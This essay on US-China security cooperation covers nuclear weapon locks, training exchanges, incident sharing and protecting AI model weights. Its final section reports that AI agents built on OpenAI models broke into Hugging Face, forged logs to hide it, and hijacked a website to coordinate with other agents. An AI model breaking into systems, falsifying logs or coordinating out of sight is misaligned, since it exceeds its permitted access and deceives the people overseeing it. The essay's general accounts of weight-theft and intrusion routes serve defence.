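The Americans had developed the lock for their own nuclear weapons, because inspectors found alarmingly weak controls on those placed with NATO allies in Europe. At one German airfield, a German pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

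Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that officials wanted locks on nuclear weapons in case an ally seized one or someone made "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), he committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held.

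A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. Publicity could encourage this without a treaty or any exchange between weapons laboratories. The Americans used press articles, a public speech by a senior official, and a meeting of scientists from both sides.

John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave the speech at an international arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He talked about precautions that a country could take without negotiating. He divided those that guarded against accidental war into administrative safeguards ("you may not") and physical ones ("you can not"). One administrative safeguard required at least two responsible people to be present whenever anyone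 handled a nuclear weapon. A coded lock is a physical safeguard, because it stops even an officer who has decided to ignore the rules.

American and Soviet scientists met through Pugwash, a series of unofficial East-West conferences on nuclear dangers. There the Americans could explain the idea in person, and the Soviet scientists could take it home to people who would never have read an American newspaper.

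The idea alone was useful because the early locks were simple. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States could explain them without giving away sensitive information about its weapons. The first was a three-digit combination lock. Later ones had four digits, and some let two people each hold half the code. Some models interrupted an electrical circuit, and others blocked a space where someone had to insert part of the firing mechanism. Soviet engineers could already build a hydrogen bomb, so they did not need help building a combination lock. They could learn from the Americans that a lock on the weapon itself was practical and that a rival's armed forces were willing to accept one.

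The Americans shared the idea of the lock without revealing how to defeat it. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so at ten seconds a try a thief could test them all in little more than a day. Wiring around the lock might be even quicker. To prevent such a bypass, American designers buried the switch deep inside the weapon and disguised it so that a thief without the manual would not recognise it. This protection depended on secrecy, so publishing the drawings would have weakened it.

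Later versions came closer to Kerckhoffs's principle. They disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock. By the 1980s experts believed that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. These locks were also much harder to copy from a description, which became important when China and Pakistan asked for American help. (The later discussion of hands-on hardening covers those requests.)

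Some protections for AI are as easy to pass on as the first PALs. A competent engineer who hears that two people should hold separate parts of the key to the weights, or that the outgoing connection should be too slow to carry them, can work out the rest. Chips that keep the weights encrypted even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer are harder to pass on, because they take years of design work that can't be conveyed in a speech.

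The PAL case is better evidence that publication gave little away than that it led the Soviet Union to lock its own weapons. The Soviet Union did install locks, but it is unclear how much the American publicity influenced that decision, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about who could fire their missiles.

### Does publication help, and whom?

Generic advice can be too vague to use. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the profile recommends security outcomes without specific instructions for achieving them, and instead refers readers to technical papers and other guidance. The teams that need the least help, because they are experienced, may be able to work from this alone.

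A standard can be generic and still be precise. The SL5 draft, for example, gives requirements for doors, walls and encryption devices without describing any real building. Written standards are weaker at conveying tacit knowledge, such as how an experienced analyst decides which of a thousand daily alerts to investigate.

The publisher also can't see whether anyone follows the advice. Governments have trouble tracking this even at home. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, an armed conflict between two NATO members led the US Secretary of Defense to discover that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Fitting the rest took two more years. The unlock code for American missile silos was reportedly eight zeros, although the Air Force has denied it. Washington would find it even harder to check Chinese laboratories, and could learn little about them from counting downloads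 in Hangzhou.

But a state can gain from adoption that it never sees. Let *p* be the chance that the rival adopts a standard because of its publication, *b* the benefit to the publisher if it does, and *l* the value of the spying access that the publisher then loses. Let *e* be the cost of exposure, which the publisher pays whether or not the rival adopts anything. Publication is worthwhile if

*p*(*b* − *l*) > *e*.

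With invented values of 10 for the benefit, 4 for the lost access and 0.1 for exposure, publication is worthwhile if the chance of adoption is above about 2%. If lost access is worth more than the benefit, publication isn't worthwhile however likely adoption is. This could well be the case with SL5 measures for a government mainly worried about gangs. Uncertainty about adoption becomes a serious problem when one state wants to base its own conduct on what the other has done. The two then need a way to check compliance, which the later discussion of audits covers.

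A rival may also suspect that the publisher has planted a weakness, and a well-known case gives it reason to. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could hold a secret that made its output predictable. Encryption keys depend on random numbers, so anyone with that secret might be able to read encrypted messages. After leaked NSA documents revived the suspicion in 2013, NIST withdrew its support for the generator.

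NIST had used a more open process to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard a few years earlier. It invited designs from around the world, cryptographers spent years publicly trying to break them, and a design by two Belgians won. A laboratory that distrusts the United States can have its own experts test the cipher and read what other countries' experts have found. The Microsoft researchers' discovery also shows the value of outside testing, although NIST took seven more years to drop the generator.

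A trap would be much harder to hide in a rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights than in a mathematical constant. The risk is greater where a standard names particular products or certificates. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, want encryption devices validated under FIPS 140-3, an American government standard. A Chinese laboratory would probably prefer a certificate from its own authorities. It could also keep the draft's rule about using two devices in series and buy them from different countries, so that a spy would have to compromise both. An omission is harder to detect. An intelligence agency with a favourite way into laboratories could make sure the standard doesn't mention it. Comparing lists of attack routes from several countries helps, at least with routes that more than one country knows about.

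Drafting a standard together would give each side more reason to trust the result. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the Biden administration created legal exemptions allowing American companies to work with Chinese organisations on standards. But joint drafting gives away more than separate publication. Delegates learn who the other side's specialists are, and a delegate who argues hard against a requirement may reveal that laboratories at home can't meet it. Working through public drafts and written comments would limit this, because each government could decide in advance what to submit.

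Finally, attackers can read standards too, and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, with estimates of who could carry out each, might help a gang choose its next move. The SL5 draft adopts rules from American government facilities that require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets, so a burglar can estimate how long he has. The draft also thanks contributors by name and job, among them OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief. They agreed to be named, and intelligence services surely knew of the senior ones already, but a public list of people working on the same problem still saves a recruiter some time.

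By Swire's test, these disclosures are acceptable if defenders learn more from them than attackers do. That is probably true for most of the 38 attack routes, because foreign intelligence services have specialists who already know them, while a small security team may not have thought of them all. The gang learns more than the intelligence service does, but to use bribery, for example, it still has to find an employee willing to take the money.

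The case for publishing a standard is weaker when it describes a weakness that nobody has fixed. Thiergart and colleagues report that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and that manufacturers don't design commercial AI chips to resist physical attack. They have good reason to discuss this publicly, because chip makers need years to develop security features and laboratories have to ask for them early. In the meantime, anyone planning to tamper with a server knows where to start, but would still have to get into the data centre.

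## What does training a rival's security staff reveal?

A written standard can require a laboratory to investigate suspicious copying of its weights, but staff need practice to recognise it. An engineer who copies 30 gigabytes on a Sunday night may be stealing a model or catching up on an experiment. Beginners learn to tell the difference by working through cases with experienced analysts. Training can pass on this tacit knowledge, but only if people from the two sides talk to each other.

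What trainees learn this way also stays useful for a long time. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) draws on his years as director of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He thinks Chinese visitors cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular facts, because facts soon go out of date. By the same reasoning, staff who have learned how to look for intruders will still be able to do so after their laboratory replaces every machine mentioned in the course.

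### How a course gives information away

A course can leak information through its syllabus, the trainees' questions and personal contact.

A syllabus shows what the instructors consider important. If American instructors spend two days of a five-day course on dishonest employees and an hour on burglary, Chinese intelligence can guess which threat worries American laboratories more. A specialist may also notice that the instructors have avoided a subject. The organisers can prevent most of this by taking the syllabus from a public document, such as RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights, but a course that gives every item equal time will teach the common attacks badly.

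Questions asked in training mostly reveal information about the trainees' own organization. A trainee who asks what to do when the whole night shift shares one administrator password has told the instructor about a weakness and when to exploit it. Good teaching makes this worse, because people learn fastest when they can ask about their own problems.

Personal contact lets each side assess the other's people and perhaps recruit them. To recruit a source, an intelligence service needs a person with access, some idea of what might tempt or frighten that person, and an innocent reason to get in touch. A list of names supplies only the first, but over a week of classes and dinners an attentive officer can find out who feels underpaid, who drinks and who has a daughter at a foreign university. Months later, a former classmate or instructor can send a friendly email without seeming odd. Governments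 can reduce this risk by sending only people they trust and questioning them when they return, but trainees who expect to be questioned will probably say less in class and learn less.

### The lab-to-lab programme of the 1990s

The United States has given China this kind of training in nuclear security. From 1984 the US Department of Energy brought Chinese specialists to its laboratories for courses on how a country keeps track of its nuclear material. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays. According to Hecker, they laid the foundation of China's system for controlling the material, starting with its two nuclear power plants.

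Contact with the military side became a formal programme in 1994, when the State Department approved exchanges between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia, one of the American laboratories, describes the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Each side contributed its own work and equipment, and the United States sent China no money. Officials from six American government bodies supervised the exchanges.

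The main project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian research institute in Beijing. Chinese and American scientists equipped a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied instruments for measuring the material without altering it. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer that displayed alarms and entries, and software for tracking the material. Chinese officials and managers could then see how the parts worked together. Prindle's account does not mention vetting staff for reliability. Workshops on insider threats came later, in the civilian programme.

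Because the vault belonged to a research institute, the Americans did not have to see how China guarded its warheads. But they learned more sensitive things by talking. After visits and discussions in the early 1990s, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked a basic safety feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside accidentally goes off at a single point. China seemed to rely on strict handling procedures instead, which would have been useful for a saboteur to know.

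An August 1997 workshop in Beijing on controlling nuclear exports was revealing in a milder way. Eighteen scientists from China's nuclear weapons academy travelled 28 hours to attend. Their questions showed that they did not fully understand what a country must promise to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of nuclear exporters. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. One of the academy's representatives said that they, in turn, now had a clear picture of how American officials, laboratories and experts worked together, and wanted a similar role for the academy in China.

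Many Chinese scholars argue that openness harms the weaker side more, because it shows where that side is vulnerable. Wu Riqiang surveys their views in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. The argument applies well to training, since the side with more to learn usually asks more of the questions. But the weaker side can refuse to take part. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined a joint study of tremors from mining, because the data might have helped the Americans work out how powerful its past tests had been.

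The institute had reason to be careful. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, who had once inspected American weapons in Europe and had since retired as head of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. He took home some rock samples with his hosts' permission and gave them to Los Alamos. The type of rock affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes distant instruments, so the samples could help American analysts estimate the size of Chinese tests.

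Intelligence specialists also came openly. Five Americans toured the test site and several weapons institutes in June 1990, and three of them worked on foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. Wu also says China knew that some of its American visitors were intelligence officers. China may have let them in because it wanted to learn from the Americans, as Hecker believes, or because it wanted them to report that its weapons worked. Either way, it knowingly admitted intelligence specialists and controlled what they saw. When Hecker led a delegation to the weapons academy in October 1994, the academy carried out a nuclear test that week without his knowledge.

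Visitors could be equally mistaken about people. At a banquet in Washington in 1979, Agnew chatted with a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang, not realising that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

### Why the programme ended

In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and Congress and federal agencies discouraged any attempt to renew it.

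The exchanges were probably not to blame for the theft. The investigation began in 1995, when an informant brought the CIA evidence that China had details of American warheads. The programme's workshops started the following year, so they can't have been the source, although earlier visits could have been. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but it advised the government against simply abandoning scientific contacts. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a reply to Cox from Livermore, the third American weapons laboratory, says that elaborate controls governed the exchanges from the beginning. Livermore was defending its own conduct, as Hecker is, but nobody has proved that the programme leaked a weapons secret.

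Suspicion nevertheless harmed people on both sides. American prosecutors held Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, in solitary confinement during an espionage investigation. He later pleaded guilty only to mishandling restricted information. According to Hecker, some of China's weapons pioneers found that even their relatives believed they had copied American designs. When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchanges, a Chinese general insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

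The training seems to have improved security. Hecker found practices at the Beijing institute lax or non-existent in 1994, and reports a dramatic change over some 40 later visits to China. He believes the lessons spread from civilian sites to military ones that Americans could not visit. China was also working with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and spending heavily on its nuclear industry, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from American help.

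Helping China secure its AI would hinder American intelligence more than helping it secure nuclear material. American intelligence had no need to steal Chinese plutonium, so better guards hardly affected its work. But it may well want Chinese model weights, and guards who learn to protect them from criminals may also stop an American agent.

### What became of the Center of Excellence in Beijing?

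Civilian cooperation continued after the Cox report and led to a permanent school. At the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, several countries promised to set up "centers of excellence" to train people who protect nuclear material. The United States and China agreed in January 2011 to build one together in Beijing. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer 2011) describes plans for classrooms, analytical laboratories and places to test security equipment, modelled largely on the test facilities at Sandia.

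Copying a test facility mainly reveals which threats the original's designers thought worth testing against. It also gives Chinese specialists a place to learn what defeats a sensor, perhaps one that American sites use too. But they would still not know where any American site places its sensors or how quickly its guards respond.

The Center also reduced the need for Americans to enter Chinese nuclear sites. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a summary of a 2014 expert meeting, notes that Americans had made only a few visits to Chinese sites with weapons-usable material, and that such visits worried Chinese officials. Most participants expected the Center to become the focus of cooperation. They also agreed that countries could share good security practice without disclosing sensitive information.

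A Chinese state body runs the Center, which opened in March 2016. Thorpe, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, says it trains people from across the Asia-Pacific in equipment testing, intrusion detection, armed response and intercepting smugglers. He thinks the two governments would find it extremely difficult to build such a place together today. NTI says competition between them has derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026, and their topics included how AI could help protect nuclear material and how attackers might use it against nuclear sites.

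China could keep the Center going after relations worsened because it owned the building and employed the staff. For the same reason, the United States has little say over what the Center teaches or to whom. A helper that wants training to continue after relations worsen probably has to accept this lack of control.

### Do courses for defenders also train attackers?

The main objection to security training in general is that people who learn which traces an intruder leaves also learn which traces to erase. There is a prominent recent example. In late 2025, *Malicious Apprentice*, a report from the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, traced two men linked to Salt Typhoon back to a student contest run by Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. According to the report, the Salt Typhoon intrusions compromised more than 80 telecommunications companies.

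Yu Yang and Qiu Daibing co-owned companies that a joint government advisory had named in connection with the Salt Typhoon campaign. In 2012 both competed in the Cisco Network Academy Cup for a university with a modest reputation. Yu's team came second in Sichuan, while Qiu's came first there and third in China, according to Red Hot Cyber. The academy taught students to use Cisco's router software and firewalls, which Salt Typhoon later exploited. SentinelOne suggests that local training by foreign suppliers can help produce people who attack those suppliers' products.

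Training a rival's students can probably help produce hackers, but the Cisco case is weak evidence of how often it does. The academy has trained more than 200,000 students in China, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim Salt Typhoon masterminds learned their trade at Cisco Network Academy*, so the two men allegedly behind Salt Typhoon amount to about one known case per 100,000 students. There may be others whom nobody has identified. To measure the effect of the training, a researcher would have to compare academy students with equally able students who learned elsewhere. Contest winners tend to be talented and keen, and these two might have become hackers without Cisco. The course covered basic skills, and they had plenty of time to learn the rest in the twelve years between the contest and the first public reports of Salt Typhoon.

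The case is better evidence of the danger of teaching a particular product. Cisco's students practised on equipment used by telephone companies around the world, so what they learned about one router applied to thousands of others. Lessons on when to question an unusual file transfer are less useful to an attacker, because each laboratory sets its own limits.

A small course for a rival's security staff would also differ from Cisco's because the rival's government would choose who attends. It could send its own hackers, so the organisers should assume that its intelligence service will learn everything they teach, and leave out any lesson too dangerous for it to have. Vetting the trainees would not prevent this, since even an honest trainee can hand over his notes.

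### A safer course on guarding model weights

If American and Chinese experts wanted to hold a five-day course on keeping criminals away from model weights, they could meet in a third country, such as Singapore, so that neither government controlled the classrooms and hotel. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, by Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, describes a partial precedent in Ghana and Nigeria, where American and Chinese scientists worked with IAEA experts to convert research reactors to a fuel that terrorists could not use directly in a bomb. China had supplied those reactors, so its scientists had less to hide there than at a weapons site. But a neutral host has its own intelligence service, and AI has no body quite like the IAEA to run the course.

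A university can also be the host. Between 2014 and 2022, Hecker and his Stanford colleagues held workshops with Chinese nuclear weapons specialists at Stanford's centre on the Peking University campus. They worked through terrorism scenarios without entering a weapons laboratory in either country. Both sides still told their governments what they had learned.

The organisers could build an imitation laboratory from rented servers for trainees to practise on. A file of random numbers could stand in for the weights, and the organisers would invent the floor plan, staff list and alarm limits. One trainee could play a bribed engineer who tries to copy the file while the others search the logs for signs of him. Trainees could ask about problems in the imitation laboratory without admitting that their own laboratories have the same ones. The organisers should use open-source software where they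 can, so that nobody practises on a product that protects real weights.

Both governments could approve the syllabus in advance and publish it. Instructors would then have a good excuse to refuse questions outside it, although they would also have to refuse some useful ones. Trainees could submit other questions in writing, and the organisers could remove any details that identify a laboratory.

The instructors should have no access to a live system that holds model weights, so that they can't be bribed to open one and are less likely to let slip how it currently works. University teachers and former laboratory staff would be suitable, but their knowledge goes out of date, which is a drawback when AI is changing how attackers work. Former staff may also still have friends at the laboratory.

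These precautions reduce exposure, but they don't reduce lost access, which depends on what the course teaches.

| Lesson | What trainees might still learn about the instructors' side | What the instructors' own spies could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Installing security repairs quickly | Almost nothing, since the advice is public | Known flaws in the trainees' software |
| Requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights | Very little, and the rule works even if attackers know it | The use of a single recruited employee |
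| Noticing an employee who secretly copies weights | Which signs the instructors find suspicious | Recruited employees, and intruders using stolen accounts |
| Responding to a break-in | What the instructors would check first, and how soon | Time inside the network after someone notices them |

The lesson on repairs suits a government that wants to stop gangs but keep spying, because its spies can get access in other ways. The lesson on suspicious employees is a harder choice, because a trainee who learns to spot an insider working for a gang will probably also spot one working for an intelligence service. A government could leave that lesson out, but experienced trainees would notice and might guess why.

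## Which lessons from security incidents can be shared safely?

Security staff learn a lot from break-ins at other organisations, and a rival can pass on these lessons without sending anyone to teach them. The risks vary widely, because "sharing an incident" can mean anything from giving a sentence of general advice to disclosing full details of an unrepaired flaw.

### Five ways to report the same theft

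Suppose a gang steals a model's weights from a laboratory in California. The gang logs in with the account of a contractor who left months ago, breaks into the backup system through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and sends the weights to a rented server. American officials want Chinese laboratories to learn from the theft. The table shows five things they could share, roughly in order of risk. Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an attacker, such as a server address or a file's fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents).

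| What the Americans share | What they would write in this case | Exposure | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general lesson, without names | Close the accounts of people who leave | Almost none | Small: old accounts in Chinese laboratories |
| A root cause | The personnel office never told the security team that the contractor had left | Low, if the laboratory has fixed the problem | Small: the same old accounts |
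| A method of attack | How the gang got from the contractor's account to the backups | Moderate: how the laboratory's systems connect and what its logs record | Moderate: any route that American spies use in the same way |
| Indicators of compromise | The address of the gang's server and the fingerprints of its programs | Low to high, depending on who else could have seen them | Usually small, because they identify one gang |
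| An unrepaired flaw | How to break into the backup software | High: a way into every laboratory that uses it | High, once a repair exists |

The general lesson reveals almost nothing, but most laboratories have heard it before. The root cause is more useful because it explains how a laboratory with a sensible rule still failed to follow it. A Chinese security manager who reads it can ask whether the personnel office in Hangzhou reports departures. A Chinese spy can ask the same question about other American laboratories, so the Americans should give those laboratories time to check their own accounts before sharing the root cause.

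Describing how an attack was carried out helps defenders recognise a similar attack in progress, but it also shows other attackers how to carry one out. Details of an unpatched flaw are the most dangerous to share, because a hacking unit can use them the same day, while defenders can do little until the software's maker releases a patch.

### What an indicator reveals about the sender

Indicators are useful because a computer can search for them. A laboratory that receives the address of a gang's server can check within minutes whether any of its machines has ever contacted that server. But the sender must have seen the address somewhere, and the recipient may be able to work out where.

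Suppose an American agency gives Beijing the address of a server that a gang has used against only one target, a bank in Shanghai. Chinese investigators will conclude that the Americans were watching either the bank's network or the gang. If the gang has used the same server against 200 organisations in 30 countries, the Americans could have got the address from any of them, so the investigators learn almost nothing about its source.

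Gangs often reuse servers and programs to save money. A careful intelligence service can afford a separate server for each important target, partly so that the discovery of one doesn't expose the rest. Indicators left by gangs are therefore usually safer to share than those left by state hackers, which suits an exchange about non-state actors.

A list of indicators can also show what the sender can detect. If the Americans list three of the gang's four programs, a reader may guess they missed the fourth. A Chinese hacking unit with a tool like the fourth then has reason to think American defenders can't detect it, and a unit with a tool like one of the other three knows to replace it.

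Delay and aggregation reduce these risks. After three months, other victims and security companies will probably have found the same server, so the address no longer points to one source. The address can also be included in a list of several hundred from many sources, without dates or victims. Both methods make the indicators less useful. A gang can rent a new server in an afternoon, so an old address will rarely stop an attack, but a laboratory that searches its old logs for the address can still discover a break-in it missed.

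Sometimes the sender has to share details immediately. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), published while hackers were attacking its document-sharing software, lists 19 file fingerprints and five server addresses. It probably revealed little about where Microsoft was watching, because the attackers hit hundreds of organisations and Microsoft openly sells security software to many companies. It also shows that some indicators quickly go out of date, since the attackers had already used several versions of one file name that differed by a single digit.

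### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

The SharePoint attacks are also the main warning against sharing flaws before a patch is available. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can protect their customers as soon as the flaws become public. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among about 100 members. Most members learned of a flaw 24 hours before the patch, and a smaller, vetted group up to two weeks before. Members could also get proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit the flaw.

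A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated the SharePoint weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin in mid-May 2025. According to Satter's Reuters report *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first known attempts to exploit the weakness also came on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released a fix. Hackers then found a way around the fix, ProPublica reported, and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one. The attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, according to the Bloomberg story *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* in Claims Journal (2025).

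Microsoft attributed the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group that it thought, with moderate confidence, was based in China. The flaws were used for espionage, and by 18 July, within eleven days of the first attempts, the third group was also using them to plant ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Nobody has publicly proved that a MAPP member leaked the flaws. In Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro called a leak the most likely explanation and noted that most of the attack traffic came from China. Microsoft investigated but said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The Chinese government denied any part in the hacking.

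The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. About eight weeks passed between the contest and the repair, and some MAPP members had notice of the flaw for the last two weeks. Hackers who found the flaw independently and struck on a random day in those eight weeks would have had about a one-in-four chance of striking after the first notice. The chance would be higher if they needed a few weeks to find the flaw.

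The dates also suggest that the June notice went only to the vetted group. If the Chinese members heard on 7 July, the hackers had less than a day to get the details from one of them and attack. They might have managed it with proof-of-concept code, but with little time to spare.

The fact that several Chinese groups attacked at about the same time is harder to attribute to chance, and experts told The Wire China it was highly unusual. But the groups could have shared some other source. For example, ProPublica had reported on Microsoft's use of support staff in China, although nobody has shown that those staff leaked anything either.

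Microsoft did confirm an earlier leak, announcing in *MAPP Update* in 2012 that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, had broken its confidentiality agreement. It removed the company from the programme. In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get a general written description of each flaw, and only when the repair is released. In the table's terms, Microsoft has gone from sharing unrepaired flaws with them to sharing something closer to a general lesson. Their customers may therefore wait longer for protection, while attackers can study the repair.

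Dakota Cary, who studies China for SentinelOne, called this a "fantastic change". Before Microsoft announced it, Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, had told The Wire China that having Chinese members was still good because it helped the United States see what China could do. Microsoft's solution partly accommodates both views, since the Chinese companies remain members but learn less.

### Where do Chinese flaw reports go?

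Microsoft's new limits depend on a country's law, so it did not have to prove that any particular company had leaked. China's rules on software flaws, which took effect in September 2021, require companies to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that this duty covers flaws in products a company uses as well as those it makes. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, shows that the duty still applies. It is unclear whether a security company that hears about a flaw from Microsoft has "discovered" it, but a company that depends on government contracts may not want to risk withholding a report.

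The reports can reach Chinese intelligence. Under the rules, the ministry shares them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso traced this route through published rules and membership lists, so intelligence officers' ability to get the reports is well established.

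The evidence that they use the reports for hacking is strong but mostly indirect. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws that companies submit to the government. Microsoft saw Chinese state hackers use more undisclosed flaws in the year after the rule took effect and thought the rule was a likely reason, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the intelligence ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. In leaked chat logs, executives at i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discuss whether they could get details of a flaw from the police ministry.

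The intelligence ministry also has its own flaw database, and 151 security companies have agreed to contribute to it. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that it receives at least 1,955 flaws a year from these companies, including at least 141 critical ones. Twelve of the 19 Chinese MAPP members found by The Wire China were among the database's official supporters. These twelve already had a routine connection with the intelligence service, although contributing their own discoveries is different from passing on Microsoft's.

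American agencies keep some flaws secret too. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw generally favours disclosure. Because there may be exceptions, Chinese officials can't assume that a flaw they report to Washington will go only to defenders. Any government's collection of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing, as the security expert Katie Moussouris warned when China published its rule.

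According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, the Chinese rule also forbids Chinese researchers to give details of a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's provider. A Chinese laboratory that finds a flaw in American backup software may tell the software's maker but not the American laboratories that use it.

An American laboratory that finds such a flaw also does best to report it to the maker, who can repair it for everyone, including Chinese users, without first telling a rival government. This works less well for Chinese software, because a Chinese maker has to tell its government within two days, so Chinese intelligence can probably read about the flaw before a repair exists.

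### How nuclear operators shared incidents across the Cold War divide

Nuclear power companies have exchanged confidential incident reports across rival blocs since the last years of the Cold War. Earlier failures to pass on warnings had helped cause accidents on both sides. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening in the reactor. No warning about this reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

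In 1983 Soviet engineers testing a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting its control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. Chernobyl had reactors of the same type. Its operators did not understand the danger when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986, and the reactor exploded.

American nuclear operators set up a confidential exchange among themselves after Three Mile Island. After Chernobyl, operators from both blocs created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its founding meeting in Moscow in May 1989 and opened regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator can send WANO a report on what happened and why. WANO passes the lessons on to other members but doesn't publish the reports.

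Nuclear plant operators shared incident reports mainly because an accident at any plant could hurt all of them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its plants even though the accident had happened in another country. Confidentiality also let plant managers admit mistakes without making them public. Sharing the reports did little commercial harm, because a power company in Ohio doesn't compete for customers with one in Ukraine.

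AI developers have some of the same reasons to share. If a gang used a stolen model to attack banks, governments might well impose restrictions on every developer, including those that had protected their weights properly. But American and Chinese developers compete for many of the same customers, and each country's spies would want to read incident reports from the other's developers. Thieves can also learn from a report on a theft, whereas a report on a stuck valve doesn't make other valves more likely to stick.

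An AI version of WANO would therefore be better suited to sharing root causes than indicators or unrepaired flaws, and its members should assume that intelligence services read everything they submit. It would also need members willing to report. WANO's operators had little to fear from spies, yet its chairman, Hajimu Maeda, warned in 2003 that they were becoming complacent and losing the motivation to learn from each other.

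AI laboratories would also need to get used to sharing incidents at home. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important tasks in AI security, with help from more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Building trusted systems to share incidents and threat intelligence came second, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

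### Published accounts of OpenAI's agents

Rivals can also learn from incidents through published reports. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by forging logs, according to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

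These details came from OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers. The Jerusalem Post also reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Both cases suggest a risk that large groups of agents could work together for months before any human notices.

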